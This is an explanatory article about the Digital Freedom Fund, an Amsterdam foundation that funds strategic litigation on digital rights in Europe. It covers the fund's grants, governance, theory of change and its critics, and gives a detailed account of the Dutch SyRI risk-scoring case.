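# The Digital Freedom Fund and strategic litigation against harmful technology in Europe

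## What the Digital Freedom Fund is and what it pays for

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) is a non-profit foundation in Amsterdam that pays for court cases about technology and human rights in Europe and helps the people behind those cases work together. It started work in October 2017 and made its first grants in 2018. By the summer of 2026 it had made 164 grants, worth EUR 5.5 million, to more than 100 organisations and individuals, according to *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (2026) by Thomas Vink, its grantmaking lead. Recipients have used the money to challenge governments over spyware, blocked websites and SyRI, a Dutch system for profiling possible fraudsters. They have also challenged companies such as Uber, Meta and Google over their use of people's data.

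The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) argues that strategic litigation, if funded and coordinated, can curb harmful data practices and automated systems. Automated systems here means software that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people, either on its own or to help officials or managers. How far DFF's claim holds depends a good deal on which cases it picks, who brings them and how much it can spend.

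### Strategic litigation and digital rights

Strategic litigation means bringing a legal case to change law, policy or practice beyond the parties to it. Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) includes an example from Spain, where in 2020 the government blocked the website of Women on Web, a non-profit that publishes information about safe medical abortion. The organisation Women's Link challenged the block to get the site back online, as an ordinary lawsuit would, and also to establish a general rule. In 2022 Spain's Supreme Court held that blocking information on the internet requires a judge's approval. The ruling protects many other publishers, but the court let the block stand for the part of Women on Web's site about abortion pills.

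The definition in Digital Freedom Fund's *About Us* adds that the case must belong to a wider strategy or movement. The reason is that a good precedent changes little if nobody makes sure officials follow it, and a lost case can still push legislators to act if a campaign has got the public interested.

Ministers and legislators can refuse when lobbyists ask them to change a rule, but a court that admits a claim has to decide it, and the judgment binds the losing side. Someone who complains to a data protection authority (the national regulator that enforces data protection law and can investigate and issue fines) leaves much of the work, and many of the choices, to officials.

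The Digital Freedom Fund's *Grants overview* defines litigation as any legal or quasi-legal proceeding with at least two opposing parties and a possible decision by an independent body. This includes complaints to data protection authorities and, if the applicant makes a strong enough case, complaints to an ombudsman or a United Nations treaty body. Some of the victories DFF lists under litigation are therefore regulators' decisions, which makes it harder to compare court cases with regulatory complaints.

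"Digital rights" is an equally broad term. It covers human rights claims that concern the use of technology or arise in digital spaces. These include claims about privacy and free expression online, as well as the Slovak case of a Romani girl who fell behind when her school moved to distance learning during the pandemic.

Litigators in Europe have several layers of law to work with:

- The European Convention on Human Rights binds the member states of the Council of Europe, a larger group than the EU. People who have exhausted the national courts can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.
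- The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets it, often because a national court has sent it a question, and can strike down EU legislation.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, governs the use of personal data across the EU.
- The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

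DFF pays for litigation anywhere in the Council of Europe, including the UK, Turkey and Serbia as well as the EU. Most cases start in national courts.

### Origins and funders

In 2016 the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy founded by George Soros, organised a meeting in Berlin for people working on digital rights, and the idea for DFF came out of it. Nani Jansen Reventlow, a litigator, became DFF's first director. She told Legal Dialogue that she and her colleagues began in the summer of 2017 by interviewing people in the field, many of whom wanted better coordination and information sharing.

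The Digital Freedom Fund promised in its launch statement that it would not litigate or lobby, but would build on the work of existing organisations. Europe already had capable litigators, including Liberty in the UK, Panoptykon in Poland and La Quadrature du Net in France. If the fund had brought its own cases, it would presumably have competed with the groups it meant to help.

The same statement cited two victories at the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg as signs of what litigation could do. In 2014, after a challenge by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and others, the court annulled the Data Retention Directive, which had obliged telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications. In 2015 it ended Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. That case grew out of a complaint about Facebook that Max Schrems,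 then an Austrian law student, made to the Irish data protection authority. In both cases a small claimant went to a national court, which referred a question to the Court of Justice, and the answer changed the law for the whole EU. Because Schrems began by complaining to a regulator, even the examples DFF chose do not fully separate lawsuits from regulatory action.

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Beleidsplan 2026-2030*, its policy plan in Dutch, still cites the Schrems litigation and the data retention ruling as the leading successes, and says such efforts remain too sporadic and poorly coordinated. This is slightly awkward after eight years of funding, though the wording may simply be old.

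Most of the Digital Freedom Fund's named funders are private foundations. Its *Funding* page lists the Open Society Foundations, Luminate, Luminate Projects, the Oak Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Limelight Foundation and the Media and Democracy Fund as current funders. Earlier funders include Robert Bosch Stiftung, the Sigrid Rausing Trust and an EU programme for citizens' rights. Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* page puts its total commitments at US$4,034,255, including some for Weaving Liberation, an initiative that DFF hosts. That is close to the total DFF had awarded in grants by the end of 2024, so losing one such funder would hurt DFF. An ethical funding policy is meant to protect DFF's independence from its funders.

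DFF has eight staff and a 2026 budget of between EUR 1.5 and 2 million. Under its policy plan, it aims to put 41% of spending into grants, 23% into building up the field and 37% into operating costs. These shares do not count any staff time as programme spending.

### What a grant covers

DFF now offers two kinds of grant. One, litigation track support, covers a case from the first court to the final appeal. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can pay for court fees, the applicant's own staff, evidence gathering, publicity and advocacy. It can also pay outside lawyers, preferably at a reduced or capped rate. Since 2024 it has also covered some work after the final judgment, such as making sure the loser pays damages. Besides claimants, DFF supports defendants, such as people facing lawsuits meant to silence them, and groups that intervene in someone else's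 case.

Pre-litigation research gathers evidence and tests legal arguments before a case is filed. DFF funds it only if the applicant already has a case in mind, and the grant cannot pay for advocacy. Xnet, a Spanish digital rights group, used DFF support to document how freelancers' personal data was being sold without their knowledge. A court later relied on Xnet's report when it ordered the Chamber of Commerce to delete the data and banned sales to private firms without consent.

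By the end of 2024, DFF had made 125 grants, worth about EUR 4.5 million, to 76 organisations and individuals for work in 29 countries.

| Grant type | Grants | Total (EUR) | Average (EUR) | Range (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation track (since 2020) | 57 | 2,494,082 | 43,756 | 5,000–164,877 |
| Pre-litigation research (since 2018) | 41 | 1,172,286 | 28,592 | 8,560–72,653 |
| Single court instance (2018–2020) | 21 | 781,010 | 37,191 | 2,889–134,923 |
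| Emergency (2018–2019) | 5 | 30,986 | 6,197 | 3,882–9,817 |
| Post-litigation pilot (2023) | 1 | 15,774 | 15,774 | – |

The average grant of about EUR 44,000 is unlikely to cover the whole cost of a case, which may take years and pass through three courts. It is also small compared with the legal budget of a government or a large technology company.

According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Application process*, applicants first fill in a short eligibility form during an open call, and staff check only whether the project involves digital rights litigation in the Council of Europe. Those who pass write a full application explaining what they want from the case, why they chose that court, why a lawsuit is a better tool than a campaign, how the people affected will take part, and what they will do if they win or lose. The Community Peer Group, whose members come from outside DFF, then chooses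 among the applications, and DFF's board approves the choice about three months after the deadline. DFF then signs an agreement for research or, for litigation, an order for each court instance. By the end of 2024 it had signed 115 such orders on 83 litigation grants, so it appears to commit the money one court at a time.

### More applicants than money

Between 2018 and 2020 DFF approved 42 of the 61 full applications it received. In 2024 it approved 25 of 85. The approval rate fell partly because DFF replaced rolling applications with two open calls a year in 2021, which drew more applicants. The grants budget grew from about EUR 606,000 in 2021 to EUR 823,000 in 2024, but demand grew faster.

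DFF received 132 applications in 2025 and funded 18% of them. Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* gives three different totals for that year's grants: 24 projects for more than EUR 800,000, 26 projects for EUR 830,000, and, in its section on finances, 24 projects for EUR 725,000. The best figures are 24 grants and about EUR 750,000, because they match what DFF announced at the time. Vink's *summer 2025 update on new grants* (2025) lists 11 grants worth around EUR 380,000, and Vink's *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* (2025) lists 13 worth EUR 370,000. The annual report's own list of new grants also has 24 entries, and 24 out of 132 is 18%, while 26 would be nearly 20%.

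Reviewers rated 85 of the 132 applications positively, but the fund could not support about sixty of those. A shortage of plausible proposals does not seem to be what limits this kind of litigation. The first round of 2026 was just as competitive, with 16 grants worth EUR 500,000 from a record 86 applications.

### Who gets the money, and who decides

In its first three years, DFF gave about 60% of its grant money to digital rights groups and 30% to broader human rights organisations. Groups in the UK and Germany received 21 of the 43 grants in that period, and 13 of 72 between 2021 and 2024. In 2024, 11 of 25 grants went to groups representing marginalised communities, including Roma, migrants, workers, prisoners and LGBTQI+ people, while only four went to digital rights organisations.

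DFF brought this about deliberately, through outreach and a programme called Digital Rights for All. It had become worried about "extractive" litigation, in which lawyers build a case on a community's suffering without much regard for what the community wants. The cases changed along with the claimants. Grants in 2025 went to the European Roma Rights Centre, over public services in Albania and Bulgaria that Roma cannot use once the services move online, and to the trans rights network TGEU, which is using data protection law to win recognition of people's gender identity. Newcomers seem to compete on nearly equal terms. That year, 11 of 68 first-time applicants (16%) got a grant, compared with 18% overall.

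DFF has also changed how it chooses cases. Until 2025, its staff assessed each application, two outside specialists from a Panel of Experts gave advice, and the board made the final decision. Vink argued in *Transforming our grantmaking through participatory decision-making* (2024) that people with experience of digital rights violations should decide where the money goes. This led to the Community Peer Group, whose ten members began with the research applications. Ćurčić, Domínguez de Olazábal and colleagues describe reviewing 22 of these in *Community-led decision making* (2025), and the group funded three. An enlarged group of 17 then reviewed all 73 applications in the second round of 2025 and picked 13. The board made the arrangement permanent in March 2026, but it still approves every grant, and the policy plan describes the group's decisions as advice.

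Members found the work slow and sometimes uncomfortable. In *One year of community-led grant decision making* (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026), the Cambridge academic Jedrzej Niklas recalled that some members favoured small local organisations while others preferred the projects most likely to have a broad effect. Di Luong, a technologist, asked for shared standards for judging projects in repressive countries, where applicants often need more money and protection. Jill Toh asked who has the time and knowledge to write a "good" application.

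Most members listed on the Digital Freedom Fund's *Community Peer Group* page are lawyers, researchers and staff of campaign groups, but they also include the Roma director of a feminist library and the head of a sex workers' rights network. Several members work for organisations that have had DFF grants, including Panoptykon and the Romanian LGBTI group ACCEPT. This is hard to avoid when peers make the decisions, and it makes the conflict-of-interest policy that each member signs very important.

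### Plans to 2030 and the AI Hub

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Our Strategic Framework for 2026–2030* sets two priorities, advancing strategic litigation as a tool for change and shifting power to those most affected by digital harms. DFF chose these over a list of technologies because it expected any such list to become outdated quickly. The Peer Group found that the two priorities can conflict when the applicant closest to a harm does not have the strongest case.

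DFF takes up topics through "hubs", groups that meet over two years to develop cases together. The first, the AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub, opened in Marseille in June 2025 with about 30 participants. It deals with discriminatory AI systems, surveillance, working conditions in the AI supply chain, and the physical side of the industry, such as data centres and the mining of raw materials. Participants are meant to prepare a case, argue it and then enforce the judgment. DFF had set aside a few months for preparation, but co-director Nikita Kekana wrote in *6 Insights from the AI Hub's First 6 Months* (2025) that this was too little. The group was not due to start gathering evidence until 2026.

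The Hub's first grant went to Intérêt à Agir, a French organisation that accuses AI companies of failing to get proper consent before taking personal data from the workers they recruit to train their systems. In June 2026 DFF also funded its first environmental justice projects, two challenges to data centres in Spain and the Netherlands. Kekana hopes to fund many more of the Hub's cases, but has asked other foundations to share the cost because DFF cannot pay for them alone.

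## The argument for funding lawsuits, and the objections to it

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Strategic Plan 2023-2026* includes a diagram of DFF's theory of change, or how it thinks its activities lead to the results it wants. The diagram starts from the problem that rights violations are increasing, the law protects people poorly, and the groups that could respond are short of money and do not work together effectively. DFF offers those groups grants, meetings and training. It expects them to plan stronger cases and form coalitions, then win judgments, and eventually bring about better laws, better enforcement and benefits for the people technology harms most.

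The diagram gives little reason to think that one step leads to the next. To get from grants to a fairer society, DFF needs five premises:

1. Existing rights already forbid many harmful systems but go unenforced.
2. Lack of money and coordination keeps good cases out of court.
3. Judgments change practice beyond the parties.
4. Cases can help even when the claimant loses.
5. The people who suffer the harm gain power.

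DFF could still make a case for funding lawsuits without the claim about power, but hardly without the claim about judgments.

### Existing rights go unenforced

The GDPR covers almost any system that uses personal data, and the EU Charter makes data protection a fundamental right, but enforcement is weaker. Golunova and Tas point out in *Guardians of Digital Rights* that public authorities often lack the staff or money to supervise technology companies. The people affected may not know their rights, may be unable to afford a lawyer, or may think it pointless to sue a large company.

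Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit, such as a campaign group, to sue on their behalf. Member states may also let non-profits sue without anyone's authorisation, except to claim compensation, but only some do. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer federation, the Court of Justice held that a group suing without authorisation need not prove that anyone suffered actual harm. *Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) counts this among the features that make data protection unusually open to strategic litigation.

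Older laws can also apply to new systems. In 2021 Poland's Supreme Court held that an algorithm for assigning judges to cases was public information, so the justice minister had to disclose its details under freedom of information law. The Moje Państwo Foundation brought the case with DFF's support.

But courts can only apply existing law. If a legislature has authorised a harmful system, judges might only narrow it. The Belgian group Ligue des droits humains challenged an EU directive on the surveillance of air passengers, and in 2022 the Court of Justice restricted the directive considerably but kept it in force. The ruling was still useful, because six months later a German court declared the mass processing of passengers' data illegal in a case that DFF supported.

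DFF seems to accept part of the objection, since its diagram lists "inadequate legal protections" among the problems. The premise fits best where a system breaks a clear rule, or where a court has room to interpret a vague one. It fits less well where a harm affects a huge group and each person's share is small. After hackers published data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's revenue agency, several hundred of them sued. One asked for about EUR 510. In that case, the Court of Justice set out the principles and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether to award anything. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou note that the GDPR does not explicitly recognise collective harm.

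### Money and coordination keep cases out of court

DFF turned away about sixty well-rated projects in 2025, which is decent evidence of a shortage of money. Some of those applicants may have found funding elsewhere, so the number of cases that never reached court is probably smaller. As evidence of a need for coordination, DFF can cite the requests for it that Jansen Reventlow heard from people in the field when she was setting up the fund.

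But a grant may not do much about the other side's advantages. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter asked in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how far people can use a legal system to make society more equal. He based his answer on a distinction between two kinds of litigant. "One-shotters" go to court rarely and mostly care about the result of their own case. "Repeat players" go to court often and can accept losing or settling some cases if that gets them better rules for the future. A welfare claimant is usually a one-shotter, while Meta and a national tax authority are repeat players.

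Repeat players gain expertise and a reputation that makes their threats believable. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), a later review of the debate, adds that a manufacturer can see which parts of a product people are likely to challenge and pay for research to defend them. The manufacturer can also build informal relationships with judges and court clerks.

The natural response is to make the weaker side repeat players too. Hofmann (2025), in *Who Does and Who Does Not Engage in Strategic Litigation*, stresses that Galanter's category, which never consisted only of the rich, can include organisations that champion people with little power. Max Schrems, for example, brought several cases and then founded noyb, an organisation that brings many more. Fahey, Terpan and Zahn (2025), in *EU law in the era of digitisation*, argue that NGOs can make up for scarce resources by working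 together. DFF's meetings should help with this, but a grant for one case does not make its recipient a repeat player. DFF recognised the problem in its plan for 2023 to 2026, which raised the idea of flexible funding for organisations to work on a broader issue over several years. Its two current grant types are still tied to particular cases.

Hofmann's data give the reply some support. He used a survey of 2,798 interest groups in eight European countries. In the previous three years, 623 of the groups had taken part in legal proceedings to promote their goals. Groups that had an in-house lawyer or often formed coalitions were more likely to litigate. Having more staff made no clear difference to whether a group used European or international law, but better-staffed groups were happier with the results. This suggests that getting into court is easier than getting what you want there. These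 are correlations, the groups rated their own success, and the survey left out companies, so it cannot show how NGOs fare against Meta.

*A Classic at 25* (1999) challenges Galanter's thesis itself, disputing whether anyone has shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there.

DFF's early grants did not cover adverse costs, meaning the opponent's legal costs, which a losing claimant may have to pay. A small charity with a fully funded legal team could therefore still decide that suing was too risky. de Iongh (2020) reported in *An Important New Node in the Digital Rights Network* that DFF planned to cover these costs under certain conditions, as the evaluators of its first three years had recommended.

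### Judgments change practice beyond the parties

The American political scientist Gerald Rosenberg gave the best-known argument against this premise in *The Hollow Hope* (1991). He argued that courts can rarely produce major social change by themselves, because judges depend on the rights already in the law, on politicians who can resist them, and on officials who must carry out their orders. His main example was racial segregation in American schools. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1954, but ten years later only about one in a hundred Black children in the South went to school with white children. The figure rose quickly once Congress and the federal government backed the ruling with money and enforcement.

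In 2022 a Romani girl in Slovakia sued the government with support from DFF and help from the Center for Civil and Human Rights, a Slovak NGO. She argued that the state had moved lessons online during the pandemic without making sure that Roma children had the internet access and devices to follow them. In November 2023 a district court agreed, finding that the government had discriminated against her because of her ethnic and social origin and her property, and had violated her right to information. The Center called this the first decision of its kind in Europe.

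For a few months the case looked like the sort of precedent DFF hopes for, but in 2024 an appeals court overturned the ruling. The claimant and the Center decided to appeal. Even a final victory would come years after the schools reopened. It could help other Roma children only if ministries then paid for internet connections and computers, which is Rosenberg's point.

DFF can reply that it never expected courts to act alone, and that its litigation grants also pay for campaigning. Several of the results in its records came from both legal and political pressure. In England, the group Defend Digital Me complained about a national database of school pupils, and the data protection authority found that the education department had broken the law. In 2021, after long campaigning and litigation, the department deleted data on the nationality and country of birth of millions of children. In Germany,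 the government sued Open Knowledge Foundation Germany for publishing an official report on the health risks of a weedkiller chemical. The group won in a regional court, and its campaign led more than 45,000 people to file their own information requests.

Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit seems to be enough. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, wrote to more than 80 schools, hospitals, restaurants and others that were using thermal scanners to check people's temperature. By early 2022 most had stopped, though many might have done so anyway as the pandemic eased.

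So it seems that a judgment can change wider practice when a campaign or a willing authority takes it up, which is a weaker form of the premise than DFF's diagram suggests. Hofmann reaches much the same view in summarising earlier research. The groups in his survey that had gone to court rated how well things turned out at an average of 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Cases can help even when they are lost

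Vink and Regan (2025), in *100 grants across 30 countries*, write that DFF always meant to use litigation to bring about wider change, so it looks for benefits other than favourable judgments, such as staff learning how to run a case or the public hearing about a problem. The most convincing examples involve information that the other side would rather have kept private. Liberty, the British civil rights group, lost several of its arguments against the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, a surveillance law, but during the litigation it forced the government to reveal that MI5, the domestic security service, had seriously mishandled personal data. Liberty and Privacy International then brought a second case, in which a tribunal found "very serious failings" at the highest levels of MI5.

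A defeat can also give campaigners something to organise around, because it shows the public how unfair the existing rules are. Hofmann cites research on groups that sued partly for this reason, despite a low chance of winning.

A theory that counts both victories and defeats as successes is very hard to refute, because almost any lawsuit will produce a newspaper article, a new contact or a lesson for the lawyers. A defeat can also set a bad precedent that binds later claimants, and it uses up money that another applicant could have had.

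DFF's best defence is that it counts a case as a success only if someone identifies a definite change and provides evidence for it. This only partly answers the objection, since even a harmful case could produce several such changes. A stricter test would be to publish what each applicant said it wanted from the case alongside what happened.

### How DFF counts results

DFF has worked on impact measurement since 2019 with Patrick Regan, an independent evaluation consultant. *Tackling the Impact Measurement Challenge* (Regan, 2020) describes a framework that borrows from "outcome harvesting", in which evaluators start with changes that have already happened and work backwards to find out what contributed to them. The method suits litigation quite well because nobody can predict what a five-year court case will lead to.

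In DFF's records, an outcome is a documented change in relationships, practices, policies or actions to which funded work contributed. Each entry has to define the change, explain the contribution and give evidence. The framework also includes quality questions about whether the claimed contribution is realistic given the evidence and the size and timing of the case, whether anyone independent has checked it, and whether the people who supposedly benefited have a say in the evidence. Grantees may use anecdotal information, which keeps the work manageable for small organisations but makes some claims hard to check.

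By December 2024 DFF had logged 221 outcomes and accepted 179 of them, or 81%, as meeting its standards. They fall into these themes:

| Theme | Accepted outcomes |
|---|---|
| The field's efforts to address digital rights violations | 32 |
| Changed or new legislation and policy | 28 |
| Coordination and connection of the field | 27 |
| Public awareness and opinion | 22 |
| Investigations or other steps towards accountability | 16 |
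| Access to justice and routes to court | 16 |
| Regional and international standards | 15 |
| Dialogue between civil society, regulators and companies | 12 |
| Conditions for the wider affected community | 7 |
| Representation of minority or previously unheard voices in court | 4 |

DFF also groups them into three areas: law and policy (44%), the digital rights field (37%) and society (19%). Law and policy made up 12% in 2020. DFF attributes the rise mainly to more cases reaching judgment, which seems plausible given how long litigation takes.

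The figures show that DFF's grantees have done a lot, but they are a poor measure of how much harm DFF has prevented. Each outcome counts once, whether it is a supreme court ruling or a new partnership between two NGOs. More than a third of the outcomes concern the digital rights field itself, and a better-connected field is useful only if it leads to other results. None of the themes covers setbacks such as bad precedents, even though Regan designed the framework to identify negative outcomes too.

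Those who report and assess the outcomes know the cases well, but none of them is disinterested. Grantees report the outcomes, and many will want another grant. DFF reviews the reports using the framework that Regan helped develop, and Regan also helped prepare the published analysis.

Working out how much the funded work contributed is even harder. In 2021 the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, a DFF grantee, complained to the European Commission that Meta was exploiting its users' data. In November 2024 the Commission fined Meta EUR 798 million for tying its classified ads service, Facebook Marketplace, to its social network and imposing unfair terms on competing ad services. The Commission chose not to act on the exploitation of data.

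The Digital Freedom Fund nevertheless describes the fine as a result of the complaint. The complaint may well have helped to draw the Commission's attention to Meta, but we can't tell how much it mattered without knowing whether the Commission would have pursued the Marketplace case anyway. The fine is about 177 times the total of all the grants DFF had made by then, so crediting it to DFF would produce a very high but almost meaningless rate of return. The result was also closer to a defeat for the grantee's original concern.

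Other claims rest on what grantees believe. Worker Info Exchange, which took Uber to court over drivers' data, thinks its litigation had a major influence on the EU's Platform Work Directive. It bases this on conversations with staff of a European Parliament committee. Those staff are a reasonable source, but lobbyists, unions and national governments were also trying to shape the directive.

### What outside evaluators found in 2020

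DFF and its original funders commissioned ODS, a consultancy that works with non-profits, to evaluate DFF's first three years. Between February and June 2020 the evaluators read documents, met more than 50 people, including grantees and outside experts, and held round tables with DFF's staff and donors.

De Iongh, a partner at ODS, was very positive about DFF, writing that the link between its activities and its goals was convincing and that nobody else in digital rights combined grants with work to build up the field. DFF had met its targets of making at least 20 grants, promoting free legal help to at least 75% of applicants, and satisfying at least 75% of the people at its events.

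Such numbers can mislead. For example, DFF met its target for free legal help by promoting the idea consistently, but the evaluators found that organisations had not taken it up.

Interviewees complained that applying took too much work for the size of the grant, and some doubted whether they would do it again. The evaluators thought the forms were reasonable, but blamed the repeated rounds of review and rules that DFF applied identically to every organisation. They also criticised DFF for being unable to commit money for a whole case, which it fixed soon afterwards by introducing litigation track support.

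The evaluators could not determine whether the theory of change was true. De Iongh acknowledged that DFF's targets did not measure its effect on society, that two or three years was usually too short to see such an effect, and that the cases' longer-term effects on policy, attitudes and case law were still unknown. The evaluators mainly established that well-informed people found the theory credible and that DFF was doing what it had promised.

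### The people harmed gain power

Strategic litigation does not automatically favour the weak. Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon observe in *Strategic Litigation in EU Law* that big corporations use it too, and that the results can preserve power relations as well as change them. Even when an NGO wins, its lawyers may have chosen the problem, the claimant and the remedy.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou provide the most detailed evidence for this worry. They examined 78 data protection judgments that the Court of Justice gave between 2014 and 2023, and classed 25 as attempts to seek change beyond the individual case. They consider these cases successful overall but "elitist" in their aims and participants. Individuals brought nearly half of the 25, Schrems was behind three, and more than a third targeted large technology platforms. Only one concerned a marginalised group, asylum seekers in the Netherlands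 who wanted to see the reasoning behind decisions on their residence permits.

The critics also argue that a victory for the majority can leave other people exposed. The court has banned governments from making telecoms companies keep everyone's communications records, but it allows "targeted" retention, including by geographical area. People in a poor district with a reputation for crime could therefore remain under surveillance while everyone else is free of it. Litigators may have unintentionally encouraged this by framing their cases as a defence of "everyone".

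The study is limited because the researchers used their own judgment to decide which cases counted and looked at only one court. Most DFF-funded cases start in national courts, and many never leave them. DFF's shift towards marginalised groups is also mostly too recent to have produced judgments in Luxembourg by 2023.

DFF largely agrees with the criticism. Since 2020 it has helped lead what it calls a decolonising process for digital rights in Europe, which aims to find and remove the ways the field itself reproduces racism, class inequality and other forms of oppression. In its plan for 2023 to 2026, DFF acknowledged that the field and its funders did not represent the people they wanted to protect, and that its own grants suited only a fairly small number of organisations, mostly in well-resourced countries. It has tried to share power through the Community Peer Group and through what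 it calls "distributed leadership", under which its co-directors delegate decisions to staff. Delegating decisions may make DFF a fairer place to work, but it does not give claimants more control over their lawsuits.

After leaving DFF in 2021, Jansen Reventlow founded Systemic Justice, which works on litigation with communities fighting for racial, social and economic justice, and wants those communities to decide what a case should achieve. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou recommend something similar, "movement lawyering", in which lawyers answer to the marginalised groups they work for. DFF is further from the people affected, because its money usually goes to an organisation or a lawyer. It can ask applicants how those people will take part, but it cannot be present when the lawyers decide whether to settle.

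DFF's own figures offer only modest support for the claim that those people gain power. Of the 179 accepted outcomes, 7 (about 4%) were changed conditions for the wider affected community, and 4 (about 2%) were the representation of minority or previously unheard voices in court. These shares may understate the effect, because social changes often come after a case has ended, when DFF has less contact with its grantees, and because a single outcome could affect thousands of people. DFF says it is looking for ways to follow up after grants end without burdening grantees.

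## Cases against governments that score and sort people

DFF's best-known grant went to a case against SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. This is a form of risk scoring, which means giving each person a number meant to predict fraud or error and using it to choose whom to investigate. The case is a good test of DFF's argument because the claimants won and the government gave up the system, so a defeat in court can't explain any other profiling that continued.

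### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies had been comparing one another's files for years before SyRI. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. A law that took effect in 2014 gave SyRI a statutory basis. Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) recall in *The SyRI Victory* that parliament passed it with no votes against, even though the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both objected.

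The procedure, which The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out in detail, went roughly like this:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. They had to specify the data, the risk indicators and the risk model.
2. They sent their files to a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency, which merged them and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
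3. The foundation ran the risk model on the coded files. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for rarer ones, and the model flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off.
4. The foundation decoded the flagged files and passed them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating.
5. The minister sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each of those people.

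One possible indicator was owning several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood while registering several vehicles in a short time. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing, education and pensions. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

A risk report did not prove fraud, and agencies could not penalise someone based on a report alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, the police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person it was about.

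The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. It launched five projects under the new law, including two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem, so the system was smaller in practice than its reputation suggests. But people in those districts could have their data searched simply because of where they lived.

### Who sued

The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten led a coalition that sued in March 2018. The coalition included two well-known writers, and the trade union federation FNV joined later. DFF contributed EUR 60,990, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm*.

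FNV heard about the case through the publicity campaign, which included one of the writers appearing on a popular talk show. FNV's active members in Rotterdam handed out flyers and helped hold a neighbourhood meeting. In July 2019, seven months before the judgment, the mayor stopped the city's use of SyRI. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, learned of the case at a DFF strategy meeting and sent the court a very critical submission.

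This is some of the best evidence that DFF can help a case through its meetings as well as its money. However, it comes from Hendrickx and Wisman, who both worked for organisations in the coalition.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion on the people affected. The Dutch government accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the dispute was about whether the interference was justified.

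The court began by agreeing with the government that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology to do it. It cited undisputed estimates of EUR 153 million in social security fraud and between EUR 500 million and EUR 1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI was unnecessary because its projects had achieved so little. In a large concession to anyone who wants to build a similar system, the court replied that the Convention did not require the government to show beforehand that SyRI worked.

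The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and self-learning software, while the government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court could not tell who was right because the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The judges assumed that SyRI did not use self-learning software at the time, but noted that the law allowed it. They also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed.

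The court decided the question of balance on the basis of SyRI's secrecy. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves without knowing what had produced it, and people not named in one could not check that the state had handled their data properly. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low social status or an immigrant background. The government pointed to its human analysts, but their method was secret too, so the court could not assess whether they removed that risk.

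Each agency judged for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent party reviewed the combined data beforehand. The government also had not assessed the privacy risks of each project, although there were only five. Considering all these weaknesses together, the court held that the law failed to strike a fair balance and declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding.

The ruling is narrower than "SyRI violated human rights" might suggest. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and said that using it only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful. Nor did the court object to risk profiles as such. Having found a breach of Article 8, it saw no need to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind the GDPR restricts, or whether SyRI broke other GDPR rules. DFF writes on its page that the court cited a real risk of "stigmatisation",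 but in the judgment the claimants make that argument.

The court also rejected several of the claimants' requests. It would not order the state to destroy all the data it had collected. It also refused to order disclosure of the risk models from two projects, and referred the claimants to the administrative courts for that request. The model therefore stayed secret, even though its secrecy was the reason the court ruled against SyRI. The court also left in force a separate section of the law that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud.

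The court ordered the state to pay the winners EUR 3,250.51 in costs, about 5% of DFF's grant. The award therefore covered only a small part of what the case cost, which supports DFF's view that good cases need outside money, even in a country where losing is fairly cheap.

### What the victory changed

In April 2020 the state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, decided not to appeal, which ended SyRI. She still intended to explore using risk models in social security. Her decision not to appeal gave the claimants a quick and final win, but no higher Dutch court ruled on the reasoning. The lack of a higher ruling probably made it easier for other agencies to treat SyRI as a special case.

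Hendrickx and Wisman report that the judgment led the employment agency to begin reviewing its fraud systems, and that many municipal councils questioned whether theirs were legal. The tax service also shut down a fraud detection system, but after investigations by the data protection authority, so the regulator deserves at least some of the credit.

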